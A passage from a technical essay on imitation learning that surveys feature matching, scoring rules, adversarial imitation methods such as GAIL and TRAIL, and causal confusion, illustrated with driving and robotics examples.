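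The driving experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Fifteen features recorded which lane the car was in, or its position off the road, and its distance from the nearest car in its lane, in steps of one car length. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The table gives the share of time in collision and the weight on collisions that produced the selected policy.

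| Style demonstrated | Demonstrator in collision | Learned policy in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

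The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collision, but the algorithm gave them quite different weights. It put a substantial reward on collisions for the driver who returned to the road to hit people. For the driver who ignored other cars, it put almost no reward on collisions and a weight of 0.81 on being in the middle lane. This result is encouraging but unproven, because Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights and they chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds.

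The experiment also shows that matching a safety feature copies the demonstrator's value for it, good or bad. With "collisions" on the list of features, the learner reproduced the second driver's behaviour as readily as the first's.

### How errors build up

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to run each policy, at least in a simulator, to find its averages, whereas behavioural cloning needs only recordings. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by the moments they match to show the possible drawbacks of using recordings alone.

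A method can match features of the reward at each step, as Abbeel and Ng's does, or it can match action values, where an action's value is the total reward that follows from taking it. The method can compare action values in the situations the expert recorded, or in situations the imitator reaches, with the expert available to give the action she would have taken there.

| What the method matches | What training requires | Worst-case loss over T steps |
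|---|---|---|
| Reward features, over the imitator's own runs | A simulator or the real environment | About εT |
| Action values, in recorded situations | Recordings only | About εT² |
| Action values, in situations the imitator reaches | The environment and an expert to consult | About εHT |

Here ε is the average mismatch per step that remains after training, and H is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from any mistake. Behavioural cloning is in the middle row, and most methods that train a discriminator are in the top row.

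Swamy and colleagues explain the difference with a cliff. On a mountain drive of 100 steps, for example, one wrong turn at the first bend could leave the car at the bottom for the rest of the trip. If the method matches reward features over the imitator's own runs, a fall adds nearly 100 bad steps to the comparison, so an average mismatch of 0.001 after training allows only a 0.1% chance of falling. But the recordings contain no steps at the bottom of the cliff, because the expert never fell. If the method compares actions only in recorded situations, the wrong turn counts as one bad action in 100, and the same average mismatch allows a 10% chance of falling. The expected loss is then about 10 steps per trip instead of 0.1.

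Consulting the expert helps when mistakes are reversible. A driver who drifts towards the edge of her lane can correct it within a few steps, so H is small and the bottom row of the table is nearly as good as the top one. Going over the cliff is irreversible, so H is as large as T and the bound is no better than for cloning. Swamy and colleagues also prove that for some irreversible problems, the imitator's error rate on individual actions has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep the total loss under control, even when the imitator can consult the expert. This is discouraging for safety, since catastrophes are usually irreversible.

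Matching reward features requires a much larger search than matching action values, because the imitator has to consider how each action affects all later situations. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there can be about 9.8 million sequences to compare. Matching action values reduces this to ten separate choices among five actions.

The choice of features can matter as much as the class of method. In a toy simulation, Swamy and colleagues had an expert fly a drone through a forest, passing trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matched the expert's average action flew straight into the first tree. DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the learner during its own flights, didn't help because the learner averaged the corrections too. The learner got through the forest when the researchers gave it moments that measured swerving away from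 trees, regardless of direction. As in the pharmacist example, matching an average had produced something the expert would never do.

### Proper scoring rules

All these methods restrict what the imitator matches. Another option is to keep a detailed model and change how training scores it. The danger is that this may also change which model scores best, without the change being obvious.

A scoring rule S(q, a) gives a penalty to a forecast q once the person has taken action a. It is proper if the person's true probabilities p have the lowest expected penalty:

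E_p[S(p, a)] ≤ E_p[S(q, a)] for every forecast q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasting the true distribution gives a better expected score than any other forecast. Log loss is strictly proper because its expected value exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution to the forecast, which is zero only when the two are the same.

Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. Suppose a driver brakes on 30% of her approaches to a junction, and an imitator forecasts that she will brake with probability q. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and what happened, it is 1 − q when she brakes and q when she doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. An imitator trained on this score would never brake. Squaring the differences makes the score strictly proper, and the expected penalty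 is then lowest at q = 0.3.

jessicat points out that the sum of two proper scoring rules is proper. If the true probabilities minimise each score separately, they also minimise the total. Her example combines the probability given to the person's action with a measure of how well the moments match. One such measure is the squared difference between the imitator's average for a feature, m_q, and the feature's value in the person's action, g(a). Its expected value is

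E_p[(m_q − g(a))²] = Var_p(g) + (m_q − m_p)²

where m_p is the person's average. Only the last term depends on the imitator, and it is zero when the averages match. This score alone is proper but not strictly proper, since many distributions have the right average. Adding it to log loss gives a total that is strictly proper, with the same ideal answer as log loss.

The extra score changes the results for an imitator that can't copy the behaviour perfectly. Of the two imitation drivers from earlier, one misses some red lights (a KL divergence of 0.01) and the other taps the wheel too rarely (0.19). Adding λ times the log loss on braking alone raises the first driver's divergence to 0.01 × (1 + λ) and leaves the second's unchanged. At λ = 20 the scores are 0.21 and 0.19, so the driver that always brakes at red lights now has the better (lower) score. An imitator that copied both habits perfectly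 would have a divergence of zero for any λ.

The ranking changes only when the weight λ exceeds about 18, a value few engineers would have guessed. Requiring the score to be proper doesn't help in choosing λ, because the ideal answer is the same for every positive weight.

### When weighting changes the answer

Multiplying the log loss by a weight that depends on what the person did may seem like a simpler alternative. For example, if braking matters five times as much as not braking, the loss would be multiplied by five whenever the person brakes.

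Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time in some situation. With braking weighted fivefold, an imitator that brakes with probability q has an expected loss of

−5 × 0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.5/q = 0.9/(1 − q), so q = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. The best-scoring imitator therefore brakes more than three times as often as the driver. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result that the best forecast is proportional to the true probability of each outcome multiplied by its weight. Repeating every braking clip five times in the training data has the same effect as giving braking a weight of five, because each copy adds its own loss.

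Extra braking can be dangerous, for example when a car brakes for no reason on a motorway. If the weights are known and the imitator has learned the tilted probabilities exactly, dividing each probability by its weight and rescaling recovers the original 10%. With a limited model, the correction will be only approximate.

The extreme case is to look only at emergencies. Lerch and colleagues discuss public reactions to forecasts, including the trial of Italian scientists for not warning people of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. When people judge forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. In one simulation, they compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist", whose predictions were too high by a large fixed amount. Over all outcomes, the average log loss (lower is better) was 1.22 for the ideal forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. Over the highest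 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against the ideal forecaster's 2.30.

A test that used only clips in which the human braked hard would give a perfect score to an imitation driver that braked hard at every opportunity.

### Weights that keep the answer honest

One repair is to let the weight depend only on the situation. If clips with a child near the road count five times as much as clips of an empty street, then within each situation the weight multiplies the loss on every possible action equally. The driver's true probabilities still give the lowest expected loss, and a model with limited capacity uses more of it on situations with children. The engineer has to select clips by what was there before the driver acted, because selecting those in which the driver swerved to avoid a child would again bias the model towards swerving.

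The imitator must also be able to perceive whatever the weight depends on. For the imitator that can't see the colour of the traffic light, counting the red lights five times only raises its rate of braking at all lights, red or not, from 30% to 68%, by the same arithmetic as before.

Sometimes a score should emphasise certain actions. Econometricians have a similar problem when they compare forecasts of large financial losses and care little about ordinary days. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed two scores for this purpose. Let A be the set of actions of interest, such as all the ways of braking, and q(A) the total probability that the imitator gives them.

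- The conditional likelihood score is −log[q(a)/q(A)] if the person's action is in A, and zero otherwise.
- The censored likelihood score is −log q(a) if the action is in A, and −log[1 − q(A)] otherwise.

Suppose the driver brakes gently 8% of the time and hard 2% of the time. An imitator that brakes gently 40% of the time and hard 10% of the time gets a perfect conditional score because it has the same four-to-one ratio of gentle to hard braking, even though it brakes five times as often as the driver. The censored score detects the extra braking because it includes how often the driver does something other than brake, though not what else she does.

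The conditional and censored scores are both proper, and both extend to cases where an action belongs only partly to A. The 2008 working paper *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* used 10,000 artificial samples from a Gaussian to compare the true curve with one that had fatter tails, with A set to very low values. Log loss weighted by outcome almost always gave the fatter-tailed curve a better score, because that curve put more probability on A. The conditional and censored scores both ranked the true curve higher, and the censored score separated the two curves more clearly.

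For numerical outcomes, another option is the score in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011). For every threshold z, it takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the number will be z or less, then adds up these errors, giving some thresholds more weight than others. The score remains proper because the weights depend only on the threshold and are fixed before anyone knows the outcome. For the pharmacist, an engineer could put most of the weight on thresholds from 4,000 milligrams upwards. She never goes over 4,000, so an imitator loses points at any of those thresholds that it might exceed. The Gaussian imitator, with 16% of its probability above the limit, would have a squared error of about 0.025 at 4,000, while an imitator that never exceeded the limit would have an error of zero.

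*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) proves that censoring works with any strictly proper rule. Censoring merges all the outcomes of no interest into one, then applies the rule as usual. The paper illustrates the need for this with a vase of six balls: one silver, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam is closer to the truth by KL divergence, largely because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, so merging orange and blue into "not silver" reduces his divergence to zero, while Pam's stays positive.

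A forecast doesn't need to distinguish between the merged outcomes, but an imitator still has to choose an action when it isn't braking. A censored score penalises accelerating through the junction no more than coasting. A practical version would add back some ordinary log loss at a lower weight, which also makes the total strictly proper again.

Forecasters disagree about whether such scores are worth using. Lerch and colleagues found that plain log loss generally identified the correct forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did, even when the interest was in extremes. In their main comparisons, though, one candidate forecast was exactly right everywhere, so evidence from ordinary days helped to identify it, and a score that discarded this evidence lost useful information. A reply, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016), considers forecasts that do well in the region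 of interest and badly elsewhere, and finds the weighted scores useful for these. De Punder and colleagues later proved that a test based on censored likelihood is the most powerful available when only the region of interest counts.

The reply describes the more realistic case for imitation, since every candidate imitator of the pharmacist will be wrong about something.

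## Training an imitator to fool a judge

Adversarial imitation does not require an engineer to list in advance what matters, as feature matching and weighted scores do. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the imitator's behaviour from the person's, and rewards the imitator for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the person's. The features the imitator copies therefore depend on which differences the discriminator detects, because the imitator gets no reward for matching anything else.

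Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. They took the idea from image generation, where one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its situations and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator's output D(s, a), the probability that the person produced this situation and action, so that it rises on the demonstrations and falls on the imitator's recordings.
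3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy towards a higher reward, −log(1 − D(s, a)).

If the driver taps the wheel during 80% of her waits at red lights and the imitator taps during 50%, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, for tapping and 29% for sitting still. The reward is then 0.96 for tapping and 0.34 for sitting still, so the imitator learns to tap more. Once it taps as often as she does, both outputs are 50% and both rewards are 0.69, so the reward no longer favours either action.

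Ho and Ermon prove that with an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. This measure has no term for harm either. By this measure, the imitator that taps too rarely scores about fifteen times worse than the one that misses one red light in a hundred, compared with nineteen times worse by KL divergence.

GAIL's practical advantage over cloning is that the imitator acts for itself during training and encounters the results of its own mistakes, which is why Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis present it as a remedy for covariate shift. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with trained computer policies as the experts. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert however few demonstrations it had, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Matching averages on a fixed list of features,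 as Abbeel and Ng did, produced a four-legged walker that did worse than one choosing actions at random. Ho and Ermon explain that such lists generally fail unless someone designs the features very carefully. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it had taken to train the experts from a reward.

### Differences the discriminator misses

Taylor and colleagues considered the same arrangement for a system that answers questions in writing. They warned that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn only to write grammatical answers. An imitation pharmacist trained this way might write fluent, polite messages that give the wrong dose, and still earn as much reward as if the dose were right.

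A discriminator generally cannot penalise a difference it cannot detect. It doesn't always need to be as capable as the person, though, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of Sudoku puzzles. If people always solve them and the imitator can't, a discriminator that can check a finished grid will identify the imitator every time. Log loss is a less clear signal, because a poor score could mean that the imitator never solves a puzzle or only that the person's answers are hard to predict.

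Doses are harder to check than Sudoku grids. A discriminator could learn from the pharmacist's past messages that she never recommends more than 4,000 milligrams a day. It could catch a missing warning about a rare drug interaction only if it had information about the interaction or had been trained on enough messages in which she mentioned it.

### Differences that don't matter

A sharper discriminator creates the opposite problem. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how it develops. Early in training, the imitator is bad at the task, so the discriminator can recognise it by its failures. As the imitator improves, those differences shrink, and the discriminator has to rely more and more on irrelevant ones. The reward becomes less informative about the task, and performance can get worse.

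Some of the remaining differences may be outside the imitator's control. If all of the driver's recordings come from sunny mornings and the imitator practises in the rain, the discriminator can identify all of the imitator's trips by the weather, and the imitator's reward is low however well it drives. Image generators have less of this problem because they control every pixel of the images they are judged on.

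Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind found this in a simple simulated task. A robot arm had to lift a red block, and people controlled the arm remotely to provide 100 demonstrations. GAIL learned this reasonably well. It failed when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks, because the discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations and could identify the imitator by any other arrangement.

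Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the imitator's practice attempts from block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the imitator from the humans. They also collected 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored the demonstrations it was trained on near 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it was classifying the new ones as the robot's.

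Blurring the discriminator's input images would not have been a good solution, because its output has to depend on where the red block is and not on the other two blocks.

### How TRAIL removes them

Żołna and colleagues propose TRAIL, a method that gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. The engineer assembles two "constraining sets", one of observations from the demonstrations and one from the imitator's attempts, chosen so that only irrelevant features could distinguish them. The simplest source is the first few frames of each recording. The task has barely begun by then, so if the discriminator can already distinguish the imitator's attempts from the demonstrations, it must be using something other than skill.

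The discriminator normally maximises a score G, which adds up log D over the person's observations and log(1 − D) over the imitator's. TRAIL changes this to

G(ordinary observations) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] × G(constraining sets)

The bracketed term is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining observations correctly, and 0 otherwise. While the term is 1, the discriminator is penalised for telling these early frames apart, so it unlearns the cues it was using without the engineer having to specify which features are irrelevant. The penalty stops once its accuracy on these frames falls below half.

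The researchers used the first ten frames for every task. In a separate test, using one to twenty frames worked well, but performance gradually declined with more, presumably because later frames begin to show the task itself.

TRAIL also stops the imitator's attempts early when they seem to be succeeding. It restarts an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for that attempt for ten steps in a row. Successes therefore stay rare in the imitator's recordings, so the discriminator can still use a lifted block to identify the person's.

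Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on four simulated tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana, and inserting one object into another. Each task had 100 human demonstrations. TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four. Ordinary GAIL failed, and behavioural cloning partly solved the lifting task but none of the others. A reinforcement learner given the same demonstrations and the true reward solved only the lifting task. GAIL with early stopping, but without constraining sets, did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion.

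They then made the lifting task harder in two ways. When they changed the gripper in the demonstrations from light to dark, as wear might change a real robot's appearance, GAIL with early stopping got worse, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators. With the two extra blocks, TRAIL earned a reward of about 180 out of 200 and GAIL with early stopping earned about 30. Without the extra blocks, TRAIL earned about 155 and GAIL with early stopping about 165, so the constraining sets gave no advantage when there were few distractions.

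TRAIL also depended on randomly varying the brightness, colour, cropping and rotation of the images the discriminator saw. Without this, TRAIL's reward with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10.

Using early frames assumes that differences between the person and the imitator in those frames are irrelevant, which could be wrong for safety. A careful driver fastens her seat belt and checks her mirrors before she moves off, so these habits would fill the first frames of every recording. If the imitator skips them, TRAIL would train the discriminator to overlook the difference. Żołna and colleagues' other way of building the sets, which records a policy acting at random in both the person's setting and the imitator's, should avoid this. Since neither recording would contain a mirror check, the discriminator could still learn that people make them. The researchers found that the two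 versions performed about equally well in the one lifting task where they compared them, and chose early frames because these required no extra data.

### Limiting how much the discriminator sees

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) had tried a more general remedy a year earlier in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*. They worried that a discriminator that is almost always right gives the imitator little guidance. If every attempt scores close to zero, a slightly better attempt scores no higher than a slightly worse one.

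Their discriminator never sees the observation s directly. An encoder first turns it into a random code z, and training keeps the information in the code within a budget:

average of KL(E(z | s) ‖ r(z)) ≤ I_c

Here E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for the observation, and r(z) is a fixed bell curve. If the codes for every observation followed r(z), the divergence would be zero and a code would carry no information about the observation. Telling two sources apart perfectly takes one bit per observation, so a budget below one bit rules out a perfect discriminator. Peng and colleagues set the budget at 0.5 and had the training procedure adjust the penalty's strength to keep to it.

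They tested the method on a simulated humanoid that learned each movement from one motion-capture recording of an actor. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's joint angles, in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with the bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
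| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck at least halved GAIL's error on everything except running, and its results came fairly close to those from a reward that experts had designed by hand. In another test, the humanoid learned to run from a video clip only with the bottleneck. The discriminator with the bottleneck responded mainly to patches of the image around the runner, whereas ordinary GAIL's showed less of a pattern.

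That last result suggests that limiting a discriminator's information can help it find relevant features, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The limit restricts only how much information the discriminator uses, so it can still rely on whatever best separates the two sources. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong general-purpose restrictions could make the problem worse when the best separator is the position of a green block. They tried spectral normalisation, a restriction of this kind that limits how sharply a network's output can change. It helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks.

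A tight budget could also make the discriminator ignore rare safety habits. Suppose an imitator behaves obviously wrongly when a child is near the road, which happens in one frame in a thousand. That difference reveals, on average, at most 0.001 bits per frame about who is driving. If the imitator also sits slightly too far left in its lane in every frame, the discriminator would do better to use its half-bit budget to detect that.

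### What recent work uses instead

Researchers still use discriminators, but some have replaced the simple classifier. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes the instability of adversarial imitation partly to a classifier that changes throughout training. In one experiment, the researchers paused the imitator's training and kept training the discriminator to see how much the reward changed while the behaviour stayed the same. They replaced the discriminator with an energy function, which measures how closely a movement resembles the expert's. Because the reward no longer comes from a contest between imitator and discriminator, it doesn't tend to drift towards leftover differences as the imitator improves. But it doesn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so someone still has to choose what goes into the recorded movement.

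*SD2AIL* (2025) still trains the imitator against a discriminator, but the discriminator is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The model also generates artificial demonstrations to add to the real ones. The resulting reward follows the task's true reward more closely, and that match is a more useful test of a discriminator than its accuracy.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, show that a discriminator's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the imitator is improving. They trained a large robot-control model to put objects on a plate by imitating a stronger model. Their first discriminator saw the robot's state and actions, and was about 99.8% accurate within a few steps. The imitator's success rate was 25.4%, against 26.2% before training. They then showed the discriminator only the positions of eight joints and made several other changes. Its accuracy fell to 78%, but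 the imitator's success rate was 26.2%, the same as before training. Success reached 68.8% in a run with a higher learning rate for the imitator, and 76.6% when each batch of practice was also used for more updates. Restricting the discriminator's inputs may have been necessary, but it clearly wasn't sufficient. The runs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of each change.

Surprisingly, the eight joint positions worked even though they contain no information about where the object is. An arm that moves like the expert's will usually carry the object to the plate, so movement was a good proxy for the result here. However, similar movement would be a poor indication of safety if a child's hand were on the plate.

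An engineer can also examine a trained discriminator to see which features it uses. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) did this in *KlaskTron-IL* for Klask, a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. They varied the distance between the peg and the ball and held everything else fixed. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned to associate staying close to the ball with good play. But the output fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, and the trained imitator hovered passively around the centre of the board.

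Besides the weak signal, speed may be part of the explanation. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the imitator issued commands of 1.0 metre per second on more than 99% of its steps. Sohm and colleagues note that the discriminator could have been telling the two apart by speed alone.

Language-model developers use related methods to train a student model when they can read a stronger teacher model's answers but not its probabilities. Zhu and Wang describe one, GAD, that trains a discriminator on text from both models. Another, ROPD, compares the two models' answers to each prompt and turns the differences into a written rubric for scoring the student. A rubric is attractive for selective imitation because a person can read it and remove criteria the student doesn't need to meet, such as "opens with 'Hello'".

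### Meeting the imitator halfway

All of these methods change the discriminator or its reward. Christiano proposed changing the demonstrations instead. In his essay on Arbital, a person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur both attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them made a given attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, as in GAIL. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, as far as he can while still completing the task every time.

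Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, illustrates the purpose with a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, something the AI player can't learn to do. Eva may then adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy that rule will keep trying to collect stars, fail, and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Under Christiano's scheme, the human looks at what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats. Christiano reads Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as the same process, except that the human doesn't adapt.

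The scheme would also help the block-stacking robot, which came closest to imitating a faster person by failing. If the person takes ten seconds over each stack, speed no longer distinguishes her from the robot, and the robot can match her by stacking successfully.

For this to work, Eva must be able to tell success at the task from failure. Otherwise, Arthur could pass for Hugh while failing. Hugh must also be able to find out what Eva is responding to. If Eva is a weighted sum of features, he might read the weights. If Eva is a large neural network, he would need explanations from Eva or a lot of trial and error. Christiano also expected Hugh to need help from other AI systems, since people may find it hard to move or write as a machine does.

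Christiano saw Eva as an extra safeguard. If she can recognise a catastrophic action, she can attribute it to Arthur, because Hugh would almost never take one. Arthur therefore has a reason to avoid such actions, and the operators can reject anything Eva thinks he produced.

In his exchange with Dai, Cohen objected that this looked like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation, because Arthur learns only what both he and Hugh can do. Christiano described the same limit. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common. Christiano hoped to raise the limit by giving Hugh increasingly capable AI assistants, but was unsure how often that would work.

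Cohen's comparison with ordinary imitation is less convincing. Some machines, such as the block-stacking robot, physically can't do what the person does. Better prediction doesn't help them, so asking the person to slow down is an improvement.

It also lets a person choose which features to give up. Suppose a driver can tell from a child's face that he is about to run into the road, but the car's cameras don't show this. With ordinary training, the imitator would have to guess when to brake. A driver who knew about the limitation could instead slow down near every child, which would slow her journey a little but give the car behaviour it can copy.

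## Finding the relevant features in demonstrations

A driver can choose which habits to give up only if someone knows which ones matter, and often the recordings are the only evidence. The oldest approach is to compare several demonstrations of the same task. The features that stay the same in all of them are probably the essential ones. In an example from Billard and colleagues' 2008 survey, a robot learns to move a chess queen forward from demonstrations that start with the hand in different places. The robot keeps only the move, because it is common to all the demonstrations.

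### Turning variation into weights

In *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004) weighted each feature of a task by how consistent it was across demonstrations. A demonstrator moved coloured boxes around a table and repeated each task five times. One task was to move a particular box, in any direction and with either hand. Another was to move every box in the same direction. The system counted how often each box, direction and hand appeared, and scored each feature by the share of its most common value. It then divided each score by the sum of all the scores to get the feature's weight.

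Suppose the demonstrator pushes the green box nine times out of ten and uses each hand half the time. "Same box" scores 0.9 and "same hand" scores 0.5, so their weights are 0.64 and 0.36. But a choice between two hands can't score below 0.5, while a choice among eight directions can score as low as 0.125. The rule therefore tends to overrate features with few options.

It identified the intended strategy in simulation and from video of people, and a humanoid robot reproduced the tasks it was able to attempt. The tasks were simple, with at most three steps. The demonstrator also knew what the robot was supposed to learn and repeated each task to make that feature stand out, which a driver on her way to work does not do.

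Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, extended the approach to continuous movements. They estimated relevance from correlations in the recorded data, used the estimates to score imitations, and calculated the movement that scored best given the robot's own body.

A simple way to weight a numerical feature is to divide 1 by its variance. The table shows this for five of the driver's stops at the same red light.

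| Feature | Five trips | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres from the line when she stops | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Metres from the line when she lifts off the accelerator | 40, 60, 50, 70, 30 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Taps on the wheel | 0, 12, 3, 20, 5 | 51.6 | 0.02 |

The imitator's penalty for each feature is its squared distance from her average, multiplied by the weight. If it stops half a metre past the line, it is 1.5 metres from her average and the penalty is about 113. The penalty is 2 for lifting off 20 metres too late and about 1.2 for never tapping the wheel. An imitator that fits a bell curve to each feature applies the same weighting automatically, because the log loss of a bell curve contains the squared error divided by twice the variance.

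With only five trips, some features will stay the same by chance. If she chooses at random which hand to rest on the gear lever, there is a 1 in 16 chance that she uses the same hand every time. Among twenty such two-way choices, about one will look essential, but more trips solve this problem.

Weighting features by how little they vary can also underrate safety. If a driver kept anywhere between two and five car lengths from the vehicle in front, her following distance varied a lot and so gets a small weight. That weight does not reflect the fact that she never let the gap fall below two car lengths.

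A driver can also have a reason for varying her behaviour. Suppose the roads were wet on the two trips when she lifted off at 60 and 70 metres, and dry on the others. If we measure the variance around separate averages for wet and dry roads, it falls from 200 to 50, and the weight is four times as large. So the test has to measure variation given the situation, which requires knowing which parts of the situation she was responding to.

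### Causal confusion

A wet road causes a driver to slow down early. Other things accompany an action without causing it, and an imitator that relies on them has a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If she brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light is already on in about 29 of the 30 pictures. An imitator that sees the dashboard can therefore predict nearly all of her braking from the light alone.

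An imitator that has learned to brake only when the dashboard's brake light is on never brakes on the road, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. An identical imitator trained with the dashboard masked has to predict braking from something else, such as the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well even though it has less information than the first.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two imitators with the same network and demonstrations, but gave one of them the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. Both learned to predict the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act, the imitator with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong,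 it earned less reward despite having a lower prediction loss.

They also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers in a near-photorealistic driving game, where one of two otherwise identical imitators could see the car's recent path. The imitator that saw the path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it covered only 145 units of distance against 269 for the other, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The recent path contains useful information, but it also reveals what the driver was just doing, which is easier to copy.

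### Testing candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues first train one network to work with any subset of the input features. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten features. At each training step, the network receives a randomly chosen set of features, with the others masked, and a list of which ones are visible. After training, it can act as if any given set were the true causes.

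The second step is to find out which set is right, and they tried two ways of doing this:

- In expert query, the system looks for situations where the different sets recommend different actions, and asks the expert what she would do there.
- In policy execution, the system acts on the basis of one set after another and records how much reward each earns.

Trying every set of features would take too long, so the system estimates how much each feature contributes to the score and concentrates on promising combinations. On the two control tasks, policy execution found the true causes within tens of attempts. GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the one task where the researchers could compare them. On two of the three Atari games, policy execution removed the whole penalty for including the previous action. Expert queries helped on the control tasks but not on Atari, perhaps because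 agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

Masking works best when each input represents one thing. If a single number mixes the dashboard light with the road ahead, no mask can remove one and keep the other. De Haan and colleagues showed this by scrambling the inputs of a simple task, which lowered the reward after either kind of test.

Both tests have safety drawbacks. Policy execution would put a car on the road while it was acting on the wrong causes, so it should be done in a simulator. It also keeps whichever features raise the reward, so if the reward measured only journey time, the search could discard pedestrians as an irrelevant feature. Querying an expert avoids both problems, but only if the expert can reliably say what she would do in a situation she is only looking at.

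In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither a reward nor an expert to question. It requires control over the conditions in which a demonstration starts, when there are no earlier actions for a feature to reflect. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert. It may keep unnecessary features, but this usually does less harm than masking a necessary one, such as a traffic light. They tested the method on only two small control problems.

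Learning a reward instead of a policy does not avoid the confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours was wrong, even with many comparisons.

### Repeating the previous action

The brake light is misleading because it reveals the driver's previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that repeating the previous action is the most common form of causal confusion, and call it the copycat problem. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. If the recording has 600 frames, a policy that repeats the previous action is right in 599 of them. It is wrong only when the driver moves off, so a car with this policy would wait at the light forever.

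They say the problem requires that the expert's actions change slowly and that the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees. Two successive camera frames are enough to work out that action, because they show whether the car moved. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the "latching problem", since the imitator latches on to its own history.

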